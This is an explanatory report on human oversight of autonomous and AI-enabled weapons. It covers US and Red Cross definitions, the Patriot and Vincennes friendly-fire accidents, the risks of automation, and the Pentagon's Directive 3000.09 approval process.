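# Human oversight and independent inspection of autonomous and AI-enabled weapons

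## What these weapons are and who oversees them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such weapons have existed for decades. Warships carry guns that automatically fire at incoming missiles, and the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s. More recently, AI has spread to small, cheap drones that steer themselves into a target and to software that suggests targets to the people who order strikes. An AI-enabled weapon is any weapon in which AI helps to find, identify, choose or attack targets, whether or not a person makes the decision to attack.

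Oversight means all the ways people with authority approve, monitor, correct and answer for a weapon. It has to guard against unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. It also has to guard against unauthorised use, which is use by someone or in a way that the responsible authority has not permitted.

### One drone, from launch to impact

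The Kolibri 10 Advance is a Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) strike drone, which a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. TAF Industries builds the airframe, and a company called The Fourth Law supplies TFL-1, an AI module that steers the drone during the last stretch of its flight. Ukrainian forces can order the drone through state procurement channels, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026).

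1. A commander decides on the attack and a crew launches the drone. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from a Washington research institute, count three to six people behind a typical strike by one FPV drone.
2. The pilot flies the drone by radio and searches the video for a target.
3. The pilot picks a target from up to 1,000 metres away. It can be a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. This is the decision that commits the strike.
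4. The module locks on and takes over the steering. The Kyiv Independent likens this sort of targeting to the autofocus on a camera. A reporter for WhoWhatWhy, who watched The Fourth Law test its system on an old Lada, saw a green marker on the operator's screen turn red at this point.
5. The drone dives and explodes. While the radio link holds, the operator may still be able to call the attack off, as the operator in that test did just before impact. If jamming has cut the link, the drone carries on and nobody can stop it.

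So a person chooses the target and can then at most call off the strike, and only while the radio link lasts. At 100 km/h (a round figure, not the manufacturer's), a drone takes 36 seconds to cover 1,000 metres. A car doing 80 km/h covers 800 metres in that time, far enough to leave an open road and enter a village. Even after this short delay, a pilot who chose the right car may be wrong about who is near it at impact.

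### Three American classes and the Red Cross definition

Most debates use definitions from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not by how sophisticated the machine is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out.

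Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets without further operator input once a person has activated it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it does not need their permission to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may track and rank targets, time the shot and home in, provided that a person made the selection. As its makers sell it, the Kolibri is a semi-autonomous weapon.

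The Congressional Research Service matches these classes to common phrases. Semi-autonomous weapons are "human in the loop", operator-supervised weapons are "human on the loop", and fully autonomous weapons are "human out of the loop". These phrases mislead people about American policy, because the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that "human in the loop" never appears in Defense Department policy, and the 2023 text does not use it either. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People can meet that standard through decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it by hand.

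The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, similarly defines these weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that after a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radar signals, and it attacks when the readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where.

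The two definitions agree about the Kolibri, since the ICRC does not count "locking on" to a pre-defined target as the relevant kind of autonomy. They differ on mines. A mine needs no AI, but the ICRC counts it as an autonomous weapon because it goes off when something matches its crude target profile. Directive 3000.09 excludes both mines and cyber weapons. States have not agreed on an international definition, so two governments' statements about "autonomous weapons" may refer to different weapons.

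Even the American scheme has hard cases. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but it cannot be a general type, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which aerial scouts spot a tank formation and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it twenty minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether drones that then hunt for single tanks in the area are still attacking the group that a person selected. The article leans towards saying they are not, because the chain of human judgement has arguably broken. That seems right, because nobody has looked at the tank a drone is about to hit and judged that it came from the original formation.

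### Same aircraft, different class

The Fourth Law plans to automate more than steering. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) lists the company's five planned stages: terminal guidance, terminal guidance for bombing, target detection and engagement, navigation without GPS, and autonomous take-off and landing. The Kolibri has only the first.

Suppose the company delivers "target detection and engagement" as an update to the module already on the drone. The crew loads the update, marks an area on a map and launches the drone. The drone searches the area, compares what its camera picks up with a stored profile of a tank, and attacks anything that matches. Because no person picked the target, the drone has moved from semi-autonomous to autonomous under the directive, and it now also meets the ICRC's definition. Its airframe, warhead and radio are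 unchanged, so an inspector comparing photographs taken before and after the update would see no difference.

The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* describes a February 2026 test in which the American YFQ-44A aircraft switched from one company's autonomy software to another's mid-mission, without landing. Both packages flew the same tasks, so the switch probably did not change the aircraft's class, but it shows how quickly the software that affects that class can change.

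Sometimes changing a setting is enough to make a drone fully autonomous. In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, of a combat test two years earlier. According to Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) in Small Wars Journal, ten drones were switched to "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar, then cut their radio links, searched for targets with on-board AI and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. Evidence about Russia is no firmer. CSIS's Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia's V2U is the closest, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

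Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on its operators' orders as well as its software. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack, which makes it semi-autonomous in practice. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do but a semi-autonomous weapon by what somebody intends it to do, so a drone that could choose its own targets, but whose owners intend never to let it, fits both definitions. This is awkward for outsiders, because an engineer with enough access can establish what software is able to do, but evidence of intentions has to come from orders, training manuals and the word of the people in charge.

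### AI that attacks and AI that recommends

Some military AI does not control weapons. Ukraine's Delta software combines feeds from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors with citizens' chatbot reports into one picture of the battlefield. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is used for intelligence and targeting. Such software can propose a target, but a person decides whether to strike it. A wrong proposal kills people only if that person accepts it, so preventing those deaths depends on how well they can check it.

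The ICRC leaves such "decision support systems" out of its definition of autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems. Bondar and Mande think this is becoming a mistake, because they see the decision to kill moving out of the drone and into the software that commands many drones at once. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further intervention. Their argument is strong, because if command software picks the target and sends a simple drone to hit it, a reviewer who examines only the drone will find nothing autonomous. But they also say their proposal would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much wider than their definition, since the definition would still exclude software that only recommends.

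Just Security argues more modestly that the Pentagon should keep its classes, spell out the edge cases and clarify where newer planning software belongs. Both arguments concern an update to the directive that President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026, in a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it (DefenseScoop, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*. No replacement appears to be public yet, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

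### Control, inspection and verification

Human control is narrower than oversight: it is the ability of a commander or operator to decide, limit or stop a particular use of force. The Kolibri's pilot has this control until the weapon locks on to a target, and for a few seconds afterwards if the radio is working. How early a person can exercise control is disputed. In the American view, careful decisions before launch can supply the human judgement that policy requires. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use, and that the user must understand both the weapon and the place where it will operate.

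Inspection is the direct examination of weapons, software, sites or records by people who do not answer to those they examine. It is one part of verification, the whole process of judging whether a party keeps a rule. If a state promised to field no drones that choose their own targets, inspectors could open up a sample of its drones. Verifying the promise would mean weighing what they found together with the state's declarations, captured wreckage and intelligence, then deciding whether the state had kept it.

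### The layers of oversight

A weapon meets the following layers in roughly this order. The details differ between countries, and the first three rows follow American practice.

| Layer | Who does it | Independent of the armed force that uses the weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Senior defence officials, with government lawyers | No |
| Testing | The armed service, under standards from the defence department's own test office | Partly: the test office is separate from the service but not from the department |
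| Command | Commanders and operators | No, they are the users |
| Investigation | Usually the armed force's own investigators, sometimes an inspector general or a court | Seldom fully |
| Domestic scrutiny | Legislators, auditors, journalists, campaign groups | Yes, but they depend on what the armed force discloses |
| International inspection | Nobody, where autonomy is concerned | It would be, if it existed |

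The armed force or its parent ministry largely runs the layers from approval to investigation. Under Directive 3000.09, even the working group that advises the approving officials consists entirely of government employees and serving military personnel. They have the clearances and the technical knowledge, but they also work for the organisation that wants the weapon. Some users fall outside these layers. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations. The command layer is also changing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials were working to set up a new command for this kind of warfare.

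Independent oversight begins with domestic scrutiny, which has some legal force in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must report to Congress each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and must notify Congress whenever it waives the directive's review. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask how the updated directive would keep autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. The Senate has also drafted rules for autonomous weapons, though the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called their path through the full Congress uncertain. But DefenseScoop describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons go through its review, so legislators may not know which ones to ask about.

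There is very little oversight beyond the state. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, but Small Wars Journal notes that the talks had produced no binding rules by August 2026. No international body has a mandate to inspect weapons for autonomy. Ukraine officially says it fields no system that selects and attacks targets without human involvement, while a Ukrainian drone developer describes a combat test of such a system. No outsider has the right to examine the drones and their software to find out who is correct.

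## How weak oversight can lead to accidental attacks

The best-documented accidents with highly automated weapons come from air defence, where official investigators could examine recorded data and wreckage and question crews. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles destroyed a British and an American aircraft. People were involved in all three decisions, but investigators traced much of what went wrong to settings, training and known faults that someone with authority could have corrected beforehand. These findings are the main reason to think weak oversight makes such attacks more likely.

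### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. According to MIT Technology Review, the system's computer classifies the objects its radar tracks and shows the results to the operators as icons on a screen. In Iraq, the crews' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

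Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado with two men aboard was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile as it began its descent. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile heading straight for them. They queried it using IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Both the British report and the American inquiry, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the crew had followed their rules of engagement.

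The RAF's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, and few of them began with the crew:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, and no cockpit warning told the airmen about it.
- The battery could send the encrypted IFF challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used.
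- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It reached its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. (The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning cut off from headquarters, not run by a machine.)
- The planners who wrote the return procedures had not taken account of where the Patriots were and how far they could shoot.
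- The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on spotting false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but their training had discouraged waiting.

At least one of these weaknesses was already known. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted IFF "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Its task force was puzzled that nobody had shown the resolve to fix the problem.

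### An order that turned out to mean "fire"

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, describes their solution in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Units could leave the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless somebody stops it, but they put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

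In Hawley's reconstruction, electromagnetic interference on 2 April produced a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. A battalion-level officer told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the supposed target, found no missile there, and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, writes that Army investigators never established for certain why the missile homed in on the jet.

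The precaution had changed the effect of a routine order, and the officer either did not know that or forgot it under pressure. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the military investigation pointed to operators at two batteries. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. His account is also more useful for preventing a repeat, because a reprimand leaves the next officer with the same ambiguous order.

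### Iran Air 655: good data, wrong report

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and displays. The Vincennes' captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship detected the airliner. All 290 people aboard the airliner died, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

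The ship's radar data were accurate, but the crew believed the Iranian airliner was an F-14 fighter descending to attack. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) established from the ship's tapes that the airliner had climbed steadily.

The mistake began with an IFF reply in a code that Iranian F-14s used. The reply may have come from a military aircraft at the airfield, because the operator's equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it moved away. One officer suggested that the aircraft was a commercial flight, but nobody pursued this. About half a minute before the decision to fire, a sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer responsible for air defence passed on the report without checking the console in front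 of him. The captain was watching large screens that could not show altitude in real time, and was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, cited an explanation called "scenario fulfillment," in which people convinced that an attack is coming may reject information that does not fit. He thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings.

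If Crist was right, better automation, such as a display that plainly showed "ascending", might have saved the airliner, but the captain might have fired anyway if Crowe was right. In that case, one cause was the standing guidance for ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crist ordered that guidance corrected after the shootdown.

### Misclassification, and why most alarms can be false

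The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a label that wrongly identified it as a threat. When enemies are rare, most alarms from even a very good classifier are false, so improving the classifier would not be enough to solve this problem.

Suppose a radar network follows 10,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. Its classifier catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The figures are invented, and the table rounds them.

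| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Not hostile | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 110 | 9,890 | 10,000 |

Only about 10 of the 110 alarms are real. A crew that accepts every alarm will fire at about 100 harmless aircraft to stop 10 attackers, and a crew that spots nine in ten of the false alarms will still fire at about 10. Cutting the classifier's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would still leave about 10 false alarms, as many as there are real ones.

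The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights in Iraq, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriots carried out only 11 engagements in the whole campaign, so 18% of their engagements hit friendly aircraft. Both rates are needed to judge a weapon, because the first measures the danger to a friendly pilot and the second measures how far a crew should trust a decision to fire.

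### Conditions the designers had not planned for

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers that level of automation reasonable for Safeguard, which would have fought in the opening minutes of a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where objects are easier to confuse. Hawley calls its software "brittle", meaning it handles ordinary cases well and ambiguous ones badly.

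Sometimes the untested condition is very simple. When eight F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew about the line, but Scharre notes that testing had not revealed how the software would react to it. Image-recognition AI can fail in stranger ways. In one experiment he describes, neural networks identified images as animals or objects with more than 99.6% confidence, though people saw only static or wavy lines. An operator can learn to expect a system to confuse a jet with a missile, but is very unlikely to anticipate mistakes like these.

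Testing can find some of these faults, but someone then has to act on the results. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify objects it tracked. According to Hawley, software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operator training never covered it.

### Operators who trust the machine

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army was confident in Patriot and then reduced both the experience of its crews and their training. In 1992 Hawley warned in a paper that relying on automatic mode was dangerous, but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, in a briefing after the 2003 war, the Army acknowledged that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to track everything else in the sky.

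Long quiet shifts make this worse. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A person who has watched a machine be right for weeks has little reason to doubt it in that minute. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, are consistent with this.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. By that measure, the battery that shot down the Tornado was close to autonomous, even though a person approved the shot. To catch this, a reviewer needs to check whether the crew had the information, time and training to say no, and not only whether a person made a decision somewhere in the sequence.

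### Tight coupling and normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. He called these "normal accidents" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. They happen in systems that are both complex, so that parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

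Perrow's standard case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre retells. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off the cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A second valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, and its warning light failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck one.

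Scharre applies the argument to weapons. The F/A-18 accident combined interference, a confusing mode and an order with an unintended effect, and in automatic mode that order led directly to the launch. He recommends requiring a person to approve each attack, because this creates a pause between engagements. In 2003 operators could still regain control of Patriot after each mistake. A fully autonomous version might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

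Other researchers are more hopeful about careful organisations. They study "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carrier crews, which run dangerous technology with few accidents because they look for small errors and learn from them. Scharre gives the example of the US Navy, which lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme covering design, materials, construction and testing, and in the next forty years it lost one, which the programme had not certified. Scharre doubts that every force and country with autonomous weapons could match this. *Machine Failing* (2024), which examines how flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents, finds that both theories are limited in scope when applied to software-heavy weapons.

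The Patriot cases only partly support Perrow's argument. Nobody could easily have predicted the exact chain of events that killed the Navy pilot. But the Army had already seen the poor IFF, the misclassification and the excessive trust, and fixing any of them might have prevented one of the accidents. Oversight could probably have made these accidents much less likely, but not impossible. Where even a rare failure would be intolerable, Perrow advised radically redesigning the system or giving it up.

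### One fault repeated across a fleet

Two weapons with the same flaw can differ greatly in how much harm they do before anyone stops them. Scharre calls this "damage potential" and compares weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both were prone to mistaking civilian radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would be much more likely to come across a civilian radar. A reusable drone with the same fault and several missiles could repeat the mistake.

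Identical copies of an autonomous weapon increase the danger because they share any software error and any weakness that an enemy can exploit, which means many of them can fail at once. Soldiers also make mistakes, but thousands of them seldom make the same one at the same time.

The average error rate can mislead because it doesn't show whether mistakes happen together. In a made-up example, 100 crews each have a 1% chance of attacking friendly forces on any given day, independently of the others. They make one such mistake a day on average, and days with more than five are very rare. The crews are then replaced with 100 identical machines that share a fault, which appears on one day in 200. The machines average only half a mistake a day, but when the fault appears, all 100 attack their own side on the same day. A commander might reasonably prefer the crews, even though they make twice as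 many mistakes on average.

A single correction can also repair every copy of shared software, but this helps only if someone notices the fault early and has the authority to ground the whole fleet.

### When two automated forces meet

Accidents become more dangerous when the other side is automated as well. Suppose two rival navies patrol a disputed boundary with unmanned boats. The first programs its boats to jam the radio of any vessel that comes within two kilometres. The second programs its boats to treat jamming as the start of an attack and to shoot at the source if they lose contact with their operators. A strong current carries one of the second navy's boats over the boundary, and a boat from the first navy jams it. The drifting boat loses contact and fires, and the remaining boats on both sides fire back, all following their instructions, without anyone having ordered a battle.

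Neither navy could have found this problem by testing alone, because each keeps its instructions secret from the other. Scharre compares the danger to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. Regulators first blamed an automated sale that set off reactions from high-speed trading programs. Later research and a criminal case against a London trader suggested that the causes were more complicated, but according to most accounts, automated trading made the fall worse. Exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices drop too fast, but opposing armed forces have no outside authority that can halt their systems in the same way.

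A person can sometimes pause to question a warning before anyone acts on it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. It is unclear what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

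War games give some support to this worry. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Such a game can reveal a route to war that planners had overlooked, but not how likely it is, because the designers decide how the imaginary weapons behave and the players know that nobody will die.

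### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

People also kill the wrong targets. The Vincennes is a strong example for those who favour more automation, because the computer had the right altitude and the crew reported the wrong one. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says AI could reduce human error in war but will introduce new kinds of error. In some attacks, missiles also arrive too fast for people to handle one by one. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board judged its missile defence a substantial success. Even Hawley, despite his criticism, wants highly automated defences against large missile salvoes.

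Scharre also recounts a contrasting incident from the 1999 Kosovo war. An American airman was steering a missile towards a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the missile into an empty field. A machine following its given coordinates would have hit the church.

Neither story settles the matter, because each is a single case and people remember striking cases. Confident estimates do not settle it either. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later.

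Better evidence would come from testing trained crews, machines alone, and crews with machines in the same situations. Testers would count the real attacks each group missed and the friendly and civilian targets it hit. They would also record how many harmless aircraft, vehicles or people each group encountered, so that they could compare error rates, not just totals. Near misses and the timing of errors would be needed too, to show whether errors happen singly or all at once. To be 95% confident that a weapon wrongly attacks fewer than one in 20,000 friendly aircraft, testers would need about 60,000 encounters without a mistake.

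The situations would also have to include surprises. Hawley reported in 2017 that, in tests of new software, Patriot crews were still having incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not go as planned.

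## Approving a weapon before it is fielded

Officials can first catch faults like Patriot's when they decide whether to develop a weapon, and again when they decide whether to give it to troops. Most armed forces say little in public about how they make these decisions for autonomous weapons. The United States has published its procedure in Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can follow it from beginning to end. The directive adds a review by senior officials to the usual process of buying and testing weapons. It also requires a legal review, which most states must also conduct under international law.

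### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon system needs senior review unless it is exempt. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers;
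- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

The last three exemptions cover only weapons that target "materiel", which means equipment and not people.

Defensive weapons are exempt because nobody can approve shots one at a time when dozens of missiles are arriving. But the exemption for defending bases also seems to fit Patriot, even in the automatic mode in which it shot down the Navy jet. Patriot aims at missiles and aircraft, and its operators can stop it. So although Patriot was behind some of the best-documented accidents, it would probably not need senior review today. It would still have to meet the directive's testing rules and pass a legal review, which apply to exempt weapons too.

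The armed service that wants the weapon first judges whether it is exempt. Pentagon purchasing guidance must require a written record of that judgement before development and again before fielding. A service that is unsure can ask the directive's working group for advice, but the directive does not require it to ask, or require anyone outside the service to confirm its judgement. If a service wrongly classes a weapon as semi-autonomous, the weapon may never reach the officials who would have noticed the mistake.

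### Two rounds of signatures

Before formal development, all three of these officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying, must also approve it.

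Formal development begins once the early design work is done. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, including sending a prototype on a real operation. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so a unit can test an autonomous weapon on a training range without the final signatures.

The officials have to verify these points:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
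|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, tactics and training let them do so lawfully |
| Time and area | The weapon is designed to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends, or else to stop or ask for further input | No separate item |
| Bystanders and other non-targets | The design and planned use account for the risks to them | No separate item |
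| Safety and security | The design addresses failures, tampering and hacking | The protections are in place, and there is a system for spotting changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that the weapon can be corrected quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate item | Training is available, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
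| AI ethics | Plans exist for following the Pentagon's AI principles | The planned use follows them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The officials look mostly at designs and plans in the first review and at results in the second. This works well for a weapon that the Pentagon develops itself. But a company may develop a drone with its own money and then offer the finished product for sale, and the directive requires both reviews only for weapons that the department will develop and then field. A finished drone would apparently go straight to the fielding review, which has no separate item on time and area or on risks to bystanders. Other parts of the directive partly address these issues, since its testing rules deal with time and area and every user must obey the law of war. Still, both items would be easy to add to the fielding list, and purchases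 of finished commercial drones make the gap more important.

The directive requires developers to minimise failures but sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level, which a weapon could reach by never firing. The requirement for "appropriate" human judgement is equally open to interpretation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government explained in 2018 that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The signatories therefore have a great deal of discretion, and two careful officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same test results.

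The officials who sign the approval get help from the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. Its members come from those officials' offices, the Pentagon's general counsel, its AI office, its operational test office and the Joint Staff. The group gathers the evidence, points out problems and advises services that ask whether their weapon needs review, but it does not approve anything. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group's job was essentially to "put the paper package together" for senior leaders.

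### An imaginary munition goes through the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. The Army's version can fly for 40 minutes and uses a camera and AI to recognise tanks. In "confirm" mode, it sends a picture to an operator, who approves or rejects the attack. In "hunt" mode, the operator draws a box on a map and the munition attacks any tank it finds inside.

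1. **Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it intended only for semi-autonomous use?** No. It is new, and hunt mode is autonomous. Without hunt mode, the munition would leave the flowchart here and go through ordinary purchasing.
2. **Is it an operator-supervised weapon for defending bases or crewed craft against fast or massed attacks on them?** No. It goes looking for tanks.
3. **Is it an operator-supervised weapon for defending uncrewed craft?** No.
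4. **Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment?** No. It carries a warhead.

The munition therefore needs senior review. The Army sends its request to the under secretary for policy, and the working group asks what the munition does if the wind carries it out of the box, whether the operator can call it off after losing the video, and how it treats a tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender. The member from the test office notices that the Army plans to test only in a desert, so the Army adds woodland, snow and a mock village. The three officials then let development begin.

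Three years later, the results show that the munition recognises tanks well in open desert but sometimes mistakes snow-covered farm machinery for them. The officials could refuse to field it, send it back for more work, or approve it for deserts alone, since an approval covers only particular missions, targets and environments. The review is meant to find such faults before they put a farmer in danger.

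Small changes to this example can change whether the weapon needs review. If the Army reprogrammed the same airframe to ram drones attacking a base, with an operator watching who could stop it, the weapon would be exempt under question 2. If the Army instead left hunt mode in the software but declared that nobody would use it, the munition could arguably avoid review with all its autonomous abilities intact, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how a weapon is "intended to function". The same question applies to the Altius drone.

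The directive requires the senior commanders who run operations to make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in ways its exemption doesn't cover, unless the weapon gets specific approval. But this rule depends on a commander under pressure refusing to use something the soldiers already have. A reviewer who wanted more certainty could ask the Army to remove hunt mode from the software.

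### When an approved weapon changes

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the original approval no longer covers it. The directive does not specify how large the change has to be.

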